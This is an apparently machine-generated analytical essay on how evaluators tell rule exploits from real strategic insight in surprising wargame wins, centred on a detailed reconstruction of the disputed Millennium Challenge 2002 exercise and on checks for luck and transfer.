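# Telling Rule Exploits from Genuine Strategic Insight in Surprising Wargame and Game-AI Wins

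## What evaluators are trying to decide

A wargame represents conflict without using real forces, and its players' decisions shape what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and try out plans, and AI researchers use many kinds of games to train and test programs. When a player wins in a way nobody expected, whoever uses the result must decide whether the win came from a flaw in the game, a weakness of that one opponent, or something that would also work in the conflict the game represents.

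*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) describes how a US naval officer found an unexpected way to win at NAVTAG, a computer training game of naval warfare. He kept his radars off and watched the clock. The computer ran the game in two-minute turns but switched to thirty-second turns when missiles were on their way. When the turns shortened, he turned on his radars and fired his own missiles at the incoming strike.

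In a real battle, no captain would get that warning from a clock. An analyst who had only the score would have credited the captain with excellent timing, and might have concluded that ships should keep their radars off until the last moment. That conclusion is plausible, since a ship with its radars off is harder to find, and a captain with some other source of warning could do the same thing at sea.

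Other cases can't be settled so quickly, such as Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment whose result people still dispute, and move 37, a play by the Go program AlphaGo that startled expert commentators in 2016. Some sponsors now look for such wins deliberately. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Gamebreaker, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2020, in which AIs searched simulations for imbalances and exploitable rules in the hope of discovering unconventional strategies that human commanders might overlook. Such a search will probably turn up both broken rules and good ideas, which evaluators then have to tell apart.

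### Sides, umpires and rules

An exercise is a training or experimental event that uses real forces, sometimes joined to simulated ones. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report on the US Department of Defense (DOD) by Congress's audit office, distinguishes exercises, which move actual forces and equipment, from wargames, which do not. It also distinguishes wargames from modelling and simulation, which analysts use mainly to get numbers. A wargame may include a computer model, but its course depends on people's decisions. A game between two AI programs is therefore not a wargame in the strict sense, though a surprising win by one of them raises the same question.

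Blue is the sponsor's side, and Red is the opposing side, which US officers also call the opposing force. The staff who run the event are called Control, or the White cell. They turn players' orders into game terms, enforce the rules, work out results and tell the players what happened. They may also overrule a result.

Adjudication means working out the results of a wargame, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists the main methods. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules, data and procedures determine the result. In free adjudication, umpires decide it by professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, umpires can change the result the rules produce, and in a consensual game, players and umpires agree on one. Rigid adjudication is older than free adjudication. Prussian officers of the 1820s used tables and dice to resolve moves in *Kriegsspiel*, the first modern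 wargame, but by the 1870s many umpires had turned to judgement because the rules were too slow.

### One score, several causes

Suppose in a land game Red sends an armoured brigade across a marsh at night and takes Blue's fuel depot on the third turn. Red wins 55 points to 20. Nobody in Control had thought of the marsh as a route.

One explanation is that an umpire read the wrong line of the combat table and mistakenly removed the depot's guards, who should have held. The win is then an artifact, meaning a game result that comes from a defect or simplification of the game and not from anything the game represents. Robert Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, gives a similar example in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), in which an umpire looks up an engagement in the wrong weapons-effects table. He adds that if a display fault puts a Red unit in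 the wrong place, nobody may excuse it afterwards as clever deception, or as the sort of breakdown that happens in war, unless the designers had provided for such things in the game.

The umpires might instead have applied every rule correctly, but with a map file that lists the marsh as open ground when real tanks would sink in it. In that case, Red's plan is a rule exploit, a winning strategy that depends on an artifact and would fail without it. This is true even if Red's commander didn't know about the map error, because a player can exploit a bad rule just by noticing that something works.

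In another version of this case, the map is right and tanks can cross on one firm track, which Blue's player left unguarded. A single company with anti-tank missiles would have stopped the brigade, and anyone who had seen the move once would post a company there. This is an opponent exploit, a strategy that wins only because this opponent has a weakness or does not know the reply.

In the final case, the score is still 55 to 20, but Blue's difficulty is real as well. Blue can't spare a company to guard the depot without opening a gap at the front, and the actual war plan leaves the real depot just as unguarded. Red has found a strategic insight, which is a strategy that wins for reasons that also hold in the real situation, so it could work there.

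Whether a winning move is an opponent exploit or an insight depends on who the real opponent would be. If real Blue commanders would leave the track open too, Red's move has value until they learn better. But players often do things in games that they would not do in war. Rubel reports that Blue players in Cold War games commonly lost their amphibious groups because they left the ships in exposed positions. He attributes this to the fact that no real lives were at stake, no subordinate commanders protested, and nothing came after the last move. A Red player who sank those ships took advantage of a habit of game players that real admirals may well not share.

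Rubel places Go with chess at the abstract end of his scale, where only the essence of conflict remains. When the goal is only to win at Go, evaluators mostly need to decide whether the winning idea would still work against a better-informed opponent. If someone proposes using the idea on a battlefield, they also need to decide whether it depends on the rules of the game.

Rule exploits are common. Weuve and colleagues note that an exploit may rely on a flaw that designers justified as a necessary simplification. In *Gaming the Game*, Frank (2012) watched cadets play a wargame meant to teach ground tactics. He looked for what he calls gamer mode, which is playing in the way that is best for winning but worse for learning, and found that it came and went in every session he analysed.

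Flaws can also go unnoticed for years. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues print as an appendix, Rubel recalls using a RAND Corporation simulation called RSAS to assess moves in a large game for war-college students. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results. The staff investigated and found that the program set the night effectiveness of Blue's tactical aircraft at only 25 per cent, a figure that apparently dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. A Red player who operated only at night would have looked highly skilled because of this figure.

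Many plans combine sound ideas with rule exploits. Suppose that in the marsh example the tanks really can cross in a night and Blue really cannot guard the track, but the brigade then holds the depot for three days only because the game does not count ammunition. Accepting or rejecting the whole plan would be a mistake. The evaluator can instead judge each claim that a particular action, under particular conditions, produces a particular effect. Here, the first two claims are sound and the third relies on an exploit, so Blue should worry about a raid on the depot, but Red should not expect to keep it. The NAVTAG example also combines a sound idea about silent radars with a worthless one about the clock.

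### What a game result can support

Even a win with no artifact proves little. Yuna Wong of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, put the usual view bluntly in remarks Seapower reported in 2023: "wargames can't prove anything and they can't validate anything." Rubel agrees that games do not give proof, but he thinks the slogan needs more support. His account is more useful to an evaluator because it explains what games can still offer.

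Drawing on the work of John Hanley, Rubel ranks problems by how much about them is unknown. An engineer with accepted formulae, accurate measurements and sound materials can be very confident about a bridge, while a pollster who samples a population can be less confident. An answer from game theory holds only under assumptions about how freely the opponent can choose. War is more uncertain still, since people may not know which elements of the problem matter, and a game about war has the same uncertainty. The knowledge it yields holds only if the many things left out of the game, or put in wrongly, would not have changed the result. Rubel calls this knowledge "indicative". At its best, a game can point to possibilities in a future conflict and to potential links between causes and effects. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that a game can illustrate that something is plausible but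 not that it is probable.

Some lessons from games are much firmer than this. Rubel mentions a homeland-security game in which a state emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. That lesson was unconditional because the federal requirement existed outside the game and anyone could look it up. Part of an evaluator's skill is finding the pieces of a surprising win that can be checked outside the game in the same way, such as whether tanks can cross a particular marsh in August, which a soil survey can answer.

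Ellison and Shepherd (2024) argue in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* that the validity of an insight depends less on whether a player's decision succeeded than on whether it faithfully reflected the player's understanding of the situation. They are right that success is a poor test, particularly when dice contributed to it, and they too mention players who craft decisions simply to "beat the rules". But sincerity does not make an insight valid either, because Red's commander may have reasoned carefully and honestly from a map that was wrong.

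How much weight a result deserves also depends on who or what produced it. Rubel gives more weight to rigidly adjudicated outcomes because an analyst can trace their causes. In a rigid game, a known system determines the outcome from the players' decisions. If the rules represent reality well, no artifacts have crept in, and the analyst allows for the dice, he or she can work backwards from the outcome to its causes, much as a historian does with a battle. In a free game, Control may need a certain situation to arise by a certain turn to meet the sponsor's objectives, so the umpires start from that situation and deduce the tactical results that would lead to it. Rubel imagines a game about command procedures in which umpires sink several ships just to give the staff something to report. He argues that such games can be good at exposing defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

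A recent experiment suggests that a win under free adjudication could also depend partly on which ruling the umpire happened to give. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI systems umpire 378 player actions from nine games twice, using the same die rolls each time. When the AI could only adjust a target number from the rulebook, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed in the second run. When it set the number by its own judgement, 14 to 16 per cent changed. Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these systems, and the experiment did not measure which rulings were right.

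A surprising win in a rigid game is still not safe to believe, because Rubel's preference assumes that the rules are good and the artifacts absent, and such a win gives reason to doubt both. A human umpire could have stopped the NAVTAG officer, but the computer did not. However, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that umpires who steer outcomes towards the average can hide real conclusions about how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. Evaluators therefore have reason to suspect the rules first in a rigid game and the umpires first in a free game, since umpires may have created the surprise or removed a genuine one.

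### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator can err by accepting a false lesson or rejecting a true one. Rubel thought the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000 produced a false lesson. The scenario put Blue on the brink of war and required very fast decisions to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small cell within Control played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly and aggressively. Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the post-game judgement was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the portrayal of national leadership was so unrealistic that it invalidated any such conclusion, even if fast command is valuable.

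The opposite error occurred with the college's games of the 1920s and 1930s. They repeatedly indicated that a fleet sent to relieve the Philippines would need the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands as bases on the way, yet advocates of sailing there directly from Hawaii prevailed until the mid-1930s.

Japan's 1942 rehearsal for the battle of Midway included a dismissal of each kind. The umpires restored a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk, and Rubel defends them because the dice had given a highly improbable hit to a type of bombing that was generally ineffective against ships. But someone asked what would happen if an American carrier force ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island, and the planners seem to have ignored the question. Taking it seriously would have meant admitting that surprise might fail, and they had no time to start again.

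Which error evaluators are more likely to make seems to depend a good deal on who welcomes the win. The result in 2000 suited an idea that the navy was already promoting, while the question about an ambush threatened a plan with a deadline. The two errors also have different consequences, and evaluators can act before they reach a final verdict. Rubel observes that the Japanese could at least have searched that sector more thoroughly, which would have been a small precaution even for planners who thought an ambush unlikely.

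The evaluator works in a rough order, first reconstructing what each side did, what Control ruled and what the players knew at the time. The next step is to check for luck, since a freak run of dice needs no strategic explanation. If luck doesn't explain the win, the evaluator applies the rule-removal test, which means finding the rule or assumption that the win depends on, correcting it, and replaying or re-scoring the game to see whether the win survives. The evaluator then tries the strategy in other models and against other opponents, including one who knows the trick and has had time to prepare a reply. These are tests of transfer, meaning a strategy's continued success in another model, against another opponent or in the real setting. Field trials and later wars bear most directly on the real setting, but they are scarce. Experts or the winner may be able to explain what the tests leave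 open. The evaluator weighs each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Finally, the evaluator judges each claim separately and states a degree of confidence in each.

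## Reconstructing the win: Millennium Challenge 2002

An evaluator has to establish what happened before judging a surprising win. Rubel borrows a procedure from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who set it out in *On War* (1832) for critics of real battles. The critic establishes the facts, traces effects back to their causes, and then evaluates the means the commanders used, partly by asking what else they could have done.

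Games complicate the first two steps. After a real sea battle, people can usually agree on which ships sank. In a game, a player orders an attack, a computer calculates which missiles hit, an expert may judge the damage, and Control may then announce a different result. The evaluator therefore has to record who or what decided each result. The evaluator also has to consider the game's code as a possible cause of a sinking, along with a good plan or a careless enemy.

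Millennium Challenge 2002 is a hard case because people still disagree about the basic facts, and the documents support parts of two competing accounts. In the popular account, a retired Marine general used motorcycle couriers and speedboats to sink most of an American fleet in ten minutes, after which embarrassed officers refloated the ships and rigged the rest of the exercise. Sceptics say he beat a faulty computer program.

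### What the experiment was for

US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on orders from Congress. In a summary reproduced by the Hoover Institution, the command described it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with over 13,500 service members at 25 locations. It cost $250 million.

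The command wanted to test a concept called rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), one of its analysts, gives the hypothesis in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that a joint headquarters could win quickly against a determined enemy in 2007 if it had a permanent core staff, received a detailed assessment of the enemy, and combined military force with diplomatic, economic and information measures. The assessment, known as operational net assessment, matters most here because it was supposed to warn Blue of what Red might do. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, report that independent analysts had already recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller trials. Anderson was on the Red team in 2002, so he was not a neutral witness.

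The experiment also had to include live troops, which caused much of the later trouble. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, explained the arrangements to reporters at the Pentagon on 17 September 2002. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), is also the original source for several claims about computer errors. Kernan said the command had linked 42 models and simulations from the different services and joined them to real units at nine sites. The large transport aircraft for the airborne landing were available for only 36 hours. If Blue lost its fleet before the landing, paratroopers and marines would be left waiting for an invasion that could no longer take place.

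Millennium Challenge used real forces, so it was an exercise in the sense used here. But the battle that made it famous was simulated, so evaluators can ask the same questions about it as about a computer wargame.

In the scenario, a faction in a country called Red had seized islands in a vital waterway and interrupted oil shipments. Most people took Red to be Iran or Iraq. Training areas off southern California stood in for the waterway, with Santa Catalina and three other islands as the disputed territory, according to *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), the navy's reconstruction of its part in the event. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded Blue. His headquarters, III Corps, had taken over at short notice when the one that had worked on the project for 18 months left for Afghanistan.

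Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), the fullest account by an outsider, draws on interviews with senior participants and on the command's 752-page final report. According to Zenko, Kernan chose Van Riper as a "devious sort of guy", and Van Riper already distrusted the command's games. In a game the year before, Control had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. This time Kernan announced that Red would be free to win.

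### The strike on 27 July

Van Riper gave his own account in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, three days before the experiment ended. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) lists the reasons for striking first. A staff member at the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, requested the report in 2013 and received a partly censored copy eleven years later (National Security Archive, 2024).

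The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption. Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf and had sent Red a declaration with eight demands to be met by the morning of 27 July. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at that deadline. He had tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he needed for a combined strike flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships passed through the strait, and he attacked.

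According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from aircraft that flew low and kept radio silence. At the same time, speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes". Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships.

The attack clearly took place. Gallup and colleagues, writing for the navy rather than for Van Riper, record that Red began hostilities on 27 July by attacking the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*'s battle group and the amphibious group led by the *Tarawa*. Their timeline marks both groups as "hit" but does not give the number of ships lost. Bell admitted to Zenko that Red had "sunk my damn navy," though he had every reason to play the attack down.

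The two sides also agree that Blue's staff failed to foresee the strike. Twelve days earlier, an assessment for Blue had noted signs that Red's forces were training to time missiles from ships and aircraft to reach a valuable US ship almost simultaneously. Van Riper quotes this assessment and asks why nobody acted on it. Cash, who had watched both sides throughout, saw the strike coming and wondered why the staff did not. He added that Bell had sensed the danger but that the staff's recommendations did not match Bell's instinct. Cash concluded that the operational net assessment had "obviously" failed.

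The failure to foresee the strike came before anyone fired a missile, so it does not depend on how the computer modelled missiles, which makes it one of the most solid findings from the event. But it may reflect this particular staff more than the US Navy. Cash conceded that the experimenters had constrained the staff by telling them which new tools to use, and III Corps, an army headquarters, had only just learned them. According to Zenko, the command's final report attributes Red's initial success largely to Blue's reliance on well-known American tactics. That would make the surprise partly an opponent exploit, though a real enemy could copy it while Americans kept the same habits.

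### Who decided how many ships were lost

Van Riper gives two counts of the ships Blue lost. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warships, who had commanded a group that taught sailors damage control and firefighting, judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships, along with other vessels. Control ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and listed as fully operational several ships that the officer had judged to be out of action.

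Van Riper reports that Control worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. If he is right, Control chose its count to keep the exercise running, and the count gives no information about whether the strike would have worked. It would then be a mistake to average the two counts or to treat Control's as a cautious estimate.

The expert's count deserves more weight as an estimate, but it combines simulation output with human judgement. Van Riper's table includes missile hits and warhead weights, which suggests that the expert took the hits from the simulation and then judged what they would do to each ship. He could correct for an overly simple damage model, but he could not easily tell whether the missiles should have reached the ships at all. The table also distinguishes ships "destroyed" from ships "out of action", a distinction that may have been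 lost in later accounts of 19 ships sunk.

When staff examined the linked simulations after the battle, they found a defect that had kept Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The expert rescored the battle without the hits by air-launched missiles, which took one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off the list.

This is a rough rule-removal test and the best published evidence about the strike. It shows that this defect alone did not produce Red's win. The correction also favored Blue, because the expert let Blue stop every air-launched missile that had scored a hit without using up any of its own missiles. Real ships would have used some and had fewer left for the rest of the attack. Van Riper reported the defect in a document meant to show that the command had treated Red unfairly, which is a reason to trust him on this point.

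However, the expert removed only the hits from aircraft-launched missiles. Suppose that the simulation had a ship hit by two missiles from aircraft and four from the shore. Without the two from aircraft, the ship would still be wrecked, but it might have made it home if working defences had also stopped three of the four from the shore. The new count would be the same whether the model handled shore-launched missiles well or badly. This kind of correction also ignores how one ship's survival changes later events. For example, a cruiser that survives the first minute can protect the ships around it in the second. Settling the matter would require running the battle again with the defences working properly against everything, and there is no record that anyone did.

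### Ships too close and defences switched off

The sceptics' version rests mainly on two other alleged defects. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a widely read blog post, says that two computer bugs probably caused the loss of the fleet, though its author could not establish which of three accounts was true. It cites Kernan's September 2002 briefing as the source for both claims.

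When a reporter asked what the command had learned from the sinking of the fleet, Kernan first explained where the ships had been. Real ships taking part in the landing had to stay in narrow lanes off California to avoid obstructing commercial shipping. When they entered the lanes, the simulation moved its ships to match. Ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon were suddenly just off Red's shore, and "that's about the time he attacked." Kernan said nobody had thought of this beforehand and the navy had complained bitterly about it.

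He then turned to the ships' defences. The program that modelled them was designed for the open ocean. In waters full of airliners and merchant ships, the simulated warships fired at the civilian traffic, so the staff "had to shut that piece of it off."

Kernan was in a good position to know about such faults, which reflected badly on his command. But he was also defending a $250 million experiment after the press had reported Van Riper's complaints, and he was much less definite than people who have relied on him since. When a reporter asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, he said it was possible, because the staff had shut off some self-defence systems, but that he had not yet been able to assess what happened. He did not say which systems were off on the morning of 27 July. Cash confirmed that there were "modeling anomalies" but did not describe them. Naval Gazing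 notes that the command's final report does not mention these faults as the cause of the loss, but the omission is weak evidence, since the blog also found the report short on detail.

The account of the ships' positions is also hard to reconcile with Gallup and colleagues' list of the real ships at sea, which included two destroyers, two submarines and the amphibious ship *Boxer*, but neither an aircraft carrier nor the *Tarawa*. The simulation could hardly have moved the *Lincoln* to match a real carrier that wasn't there. It may have moved whole formations along with the *Boxer*, as Kernan's wording suggests, but an evaluator would want to see the logged positions before accepting that the error exposed the carrier.

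It is also unclear that Blue's ships should have been far from land. Blue was trying to reopen a strait, and ships passing through one cannot stay over the horizon from both shores. Blue already had forces inside the Gulf because Control had moved the scenario forward before play began and let Blue deploy without interference. Red had wanted to lay mines and fire on US ships from merchant vessels during this period, but Control refused. Van Riper complained that this deprived Red of much of its strategy, though the unopposed deployment also put Blue's fleet within his range.

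Kernan's account of the defences is harder to dismiss. It only partly matches the defect that the expert corrected for. Kernan described a deliberate decision to switch off self-defence systems, while Van Riper described an unnoticed fault that affected only air-launched missiles, so there may have been two separate problems. If the ships' own defences were off against every kind of missile, the expert's correction was far too small, and Zenko's description of a radar system that the attack "overwhelmed" is wrong, because the system would not have been working.

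Switching everything back on would not give a fair result either. Kernan said that real ships would not fire on civilian traffic, but in 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed 290 people. Crews who fear such a mistake may hold their fire for crucial seconds. A realistic model would need working defences and crews who sometimes hesitate to use them, but in the program ships could only fire at everything or not fire at all.

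### The charge that Red used impossible forces

A third account accuses Van Riper of cheating. Naval Gazing attributes it to Stuart Slade, a naval analyst at the consultancy Forecast International. Slade claimed that Red invented the forces it used in the strike, and that the small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blog calls this account plausible but a little less likely than its other two.

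This is the weakest of the accounts because it is secondhand and names no unit that Red should not have had. Van Riper writes that his team had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it requested. Stronger evidence is that Cash could see both sides' forces throughout, and neither he nor Kernan accused Red of inventing any when they defended the experiment in public. If Red had invented forces, saying so would have been their best answer to the reporters. The complaint about the boats could still be right, but it would not affect missiles launched from the shore, aircraft or merchant ships.

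The documents do show that Blue used impossible forces. The command allowed Blue some weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to have by 2007, including an airborne laser. Van Riper calculated that Blue's ships fired 117 ballistic missile interceptors, when only 50 would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in that part of the battle. Gallup and colleagues found a similar problem from the navy's side. The simulations barely tracked how many missiles a ship had left, and Blue's ships used Harpoons, expensive anti-ship missiles, to destroy small motor boats.

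Because Blue had these advantages, an evaluator cannot find the true result by correcting only the errors that favoured one side. The advantages do not cancel out whatever errors favoured Red, though. A generous supply of missiles would not have helped Blue on 27 July if its ships couldn't fire them.

### The refloated fleet and the script

After the strike, Gary Luck, the retired general who led Control, told Kernan by phone that Van Riper had "slimed" all the ships. Troops were waiting in North Carolina and California for the landing. Kernan ordered Control to refloat the fleet, and later told Zenko that he had not had much choice.

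Refloating a fleet is ordinary practice in wargames, though people often treat it as the scandal of Millennium Challenge 2002. It lets an expensive event still serve its other purposes, and it doesn't harm the evidence if Control keeps the original result and tells everyone which result is which. An officer quoted by Dawn defended the practice: "You can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever."

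Restoring the fleet can even help an evaluator, because the loser can face the same trick again after seeing it once. Zenko reports that Bell's team applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off later ones. But Red soon lost much of its freedom to act, so the second round was not a fair test of whether the strike worked only against an unprepared opponent.

According to Van Riper, Red could not begin a significant attack at night except in response to Blue. By 29 July Control had changed the night rules twice, and the final version stated that Red "will not initiate combat but Blue may." The same day, the exercise's director began to bypass Van Riper and send instructions to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper reproduces messages instructing Red's units to switch on particular air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that did not clear a path for the landing, the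 staff would turn off the remaining defences in the computer.

Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded, and the director refused. Six days into the exercise he gave up command and stayed on as an adviser, but the scripting continued. When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four disputed islands, Control told Red to surrender two of them. Blue's sensors also could not find Red's commander, so Control supplied his location each day until a raid killed him, as scheduled, on 9 August.

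The command's leaders defended these decisions. Kernan argued that in a real war Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but in the exercise it had the aircraft for only 36 hours, and the available training areas restricted where it could land. Cash objected that chemical weapons did not suit the "persona" the designers had written for Red's commander. Van Riper had already heard this objection from the exercise's director, and he wrote in his August report that he had followed the persona supplied to him, which included a willingness to use such weapons. Kernan's point about the practical limits is fair and explains why Control intervened, but it does not make the results after the intervention any more informative about war.

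There is no longer any real dispute that the outcome was scripted. The command that ran the exercise conceded in its final report, as Zenko quotes it, that Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted," and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. The vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted in 2002 that nobody had rigged the exercise, but the command's admission is very strong testimony because it went against the command's own interest and agreed with its chief critic.

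The scripting undermines Blue's win at the end, but it isn't evidence for or against Red's earlier win, which came before Control began steering Red's forces. A programming fault on 27 July would be a fault however Control behaved on 29 July. Readers who learn that the later part was rigged in Blue's favour can easily overlook this and assume that Red won the earlier part fairly.

### Judging Red's methods separately

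Clausewitz's last step is to evaluate the means, and Red's plan combined at least four of them.

Van Riper's best-known tactic was using couriers for his most sensitive messages, because he knew Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic. He also relied on general orders given in advance and on officers who knew each other well. Control towers used flashing lights to direct aircraft before take-off. He called this approach being "in command and out of control." The staff who worked out how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications at first assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once its main network failed, as they expected a modern force to do. They changed their minds only after Van Riper's team briefed them in detail.

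Couriers avoid interception but are slow, so Red would have had an unfair advantage if its messages arrived instantly. Naval Gazing mentions claims that the motorcycles travelled "at the speed of radio" but leaves open whether they are true. Van Riper describes the couriers but gives no travel times. He says he kept in touch with his air, land and sea commanders by "visits" to the rooms where they sat, which would have taken a real commander hours. If nobody added a delay, Red had fast and perfectly secure communications that no real army could have had. An evaluator could check this by comparing the time of each visit with when Red's units next acted.

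The delay may not have mattered much for the first strike, though. A columnist for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in October 2002 that couriers suit a planned offensive because they can deliver orders in advance. Red had planned the 27 July strike and rehearsed it the day before. According to leaked reports in the same column, the signal to attack was a code word in the broadcast call to prayer, which would have reached everyone at once without revealing anything. The columnist thought that couriers would be a serious handicap later, when Red had to react to a faster enemy. By then Control was making many of Red's decisions, so the exercise is not a good test of whether couriers can support a whole campaign. Using them to conceal a prepared attack is still a plausible insight.

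The massed missiles probably did most of the damage. The tactic is sound in principle, because a ship can engage only so many missiles at once and a large enough salvo will get some through. We don't know how large a salvo Red would have needed against these ships, because that depends on how far they were from shore and whether their defences were working, both of which are disputed. The expert's second count shows that Red could have won the simulation without the air-launched missiles, but not that the remaining missiles would have been enough in a real battle at sea.

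Of the explanations for the win, the small boats have the least support, despite their fame. In Zenko's account they rush the fleet together with the missiles, and in the leaks that the Naval Institute's columnist relied on they destroy much of the amphibious force almost alone. But in his report, Van Riper lists small boats among several unconventional assets, along with fishing vessels and mini-submarines, and concludes: "These had minimal effects." He was writing within weeks of the event and had every reason to praise his own methods, yet he claimed less for the boats than people who cite Millennium Challenge as proof that they can destroy a carrier group. His remark may refer to the whole exercise and not only to 27 July, but it is still hard to reconcile with a battle won by speedboats.

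The columnist also questioned the timing of the attack. Boats circling for days in narrow waters could make their presence seem normal, which is a promising deception, but they would then have to reach all the main ships at nearly the same moment. If they hit one ship early, the others could defend themselves. It is unclear whether the simulation made Red's boats deal with this problem.

Van Riper had good reason to strike first. His enemy had announced a policy of pre-emption, set a deadline, refused to talk and sailed within range. A real commander with the same information might well have struck first too, and Blue's planners ought to have considered that possibility.

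Part of that situation was artificial, however. Van Riper acknowledged that the exercise could not have allowed negotiations to succeed, because there would then have been no war to fight. Blue therefore looked more determined to attack than a real American government might have. Kernan also complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", and Naval Gazing suspects that he timed the strike using knowledge that only a participant in an exercise would have. But the declaration's deadline, which Van Riper received as part of the game, is enough to explain the strike's timing.

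The result supports the claim that Red could have gained surprise by attacking first, but offers almost no support for the claim that doing so would have served its aims. Red wanted to keep its regime in power and reduce the American presence in the region. Sinking a carrier might have driven the Americans out, or it might have started a much larger war that destroyed the regime. Control restored the fleet and continued the exercise as though the disaster had not happened, so nobody found out how Blue's government would have responded.

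### What later fighting at sea adds

Several navies have since fought enemies who attacked from nearby coasts with missiles and small craft. These battles are evidence about Red's methods only if the evaluator compares causes as well as outcomes.

In the Black Sea, Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022 with missiles launched from land. In February 2024 its explosive boats sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* and, two weeks later, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*. These results make it harder to dismiss either shore-launched missiles or attacks by groups of small craft. But the Ukrainian boats were uncrewed, and operators steered them remotely using cameras and radio links, while Van Riper's plan avoided electronic communications where possible. The Ukrainian boats' success is therefore weak evidence of how crewed speedboats would perform when following orders given in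 advance.

By contrast, American warships in the Red Sea shot down or avoided all the missiles and drones that Yemen's Houthi movement fired at them from late 2023 up to the ceasefire of January 2025. The Houthis did sink merchant ships, including the *Tutor* in June 2024, after an explosive boat struck it. The warships' record shows that modern defences can work well when crews are alert and the systems are on. However, most of the attacks involved far fewer missiles than Red is supposed to have fired at once, and they came after the crews knew they were in danger, so we cannot infer from them what a large surprise salvo would have done.

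The Gulf is the closest geographic match to the exercise, and the best-known small-boat battle there went badly for the boats. Naval Gazing cites the fighting near Bubiyan Island during the 1991 Gulf War, in which helicopters destroyed Iraqi craft that could not defend themselves against air attack. But those craft were trying to escape in the middle of a war, whereas Red's boats attacked before one had begun. To compare any later Gulf clash with the exercise, an analyst would have to know how many missiles arrived together, how much warning the crews had, how far they were from shore and whether they were free to fire.

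Even a real battle that closely resembled the 2002 strike could show only that such an attack is possible, not that the simulation had calculated this one correctly, because a faulty program can produce an outcome that also happens in reality. The general danger was already known in 2002, since Egyptian missile boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. We should expect missiles to sink some warships whether or not the simulated fleet's defences were working on 27 July 2002, so later sinkings have a likelihood ratio close to one on that question. The evidence that would settle it is in the simulation's logs, which would show where each ship was and which of its defences were on.

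## Ruling out luck and selection

A win by itself is weak evidence about why a strategy won. A rule exploit tends to win the game, and so does a strategy that would work in war. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a rule exploit would win a game nine times in ten and a genuine insight eight times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. If the evaluator initially thought the two explanations equally likely, a win would raise the probability of an exploit from 50 to 53 per cent. More wins in the same game would not help much, because both kinds of strategy should keep winning there.

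The win is evidence that the plan was not ordinary. If ordinary plans win this game one time in ten and insightful plans win eight times in ten, a win is eight times as probable from an insightful plan as from an ordinary one. But an ordinary plan can still win by luck, and someone who tries enough ordinary plans will eventually find one that wins. Checks for luck and selection usually take little effort, so it makes sense to do them early.

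### Dice games and capabilities games

Rubel describes a board game from an elective course at the US Naval War College, in which a small Red force badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. To reflect Red's weakness, the rules gave it a hit only if it rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die. Red did so five times in a row, and Blue's player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000.

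An evaluator with a record of the dice rolls can often tell whether a game's result depended on the rolls or on what the forces could do and how the players used them. For example, five rolls with a 20 per cent chance of a hit on each produce one hit on average, and three or more only about 6 per cent of the time. If Red needed three hits to win, it would have lost about 94 games out of 100 with the same orders from both sides.

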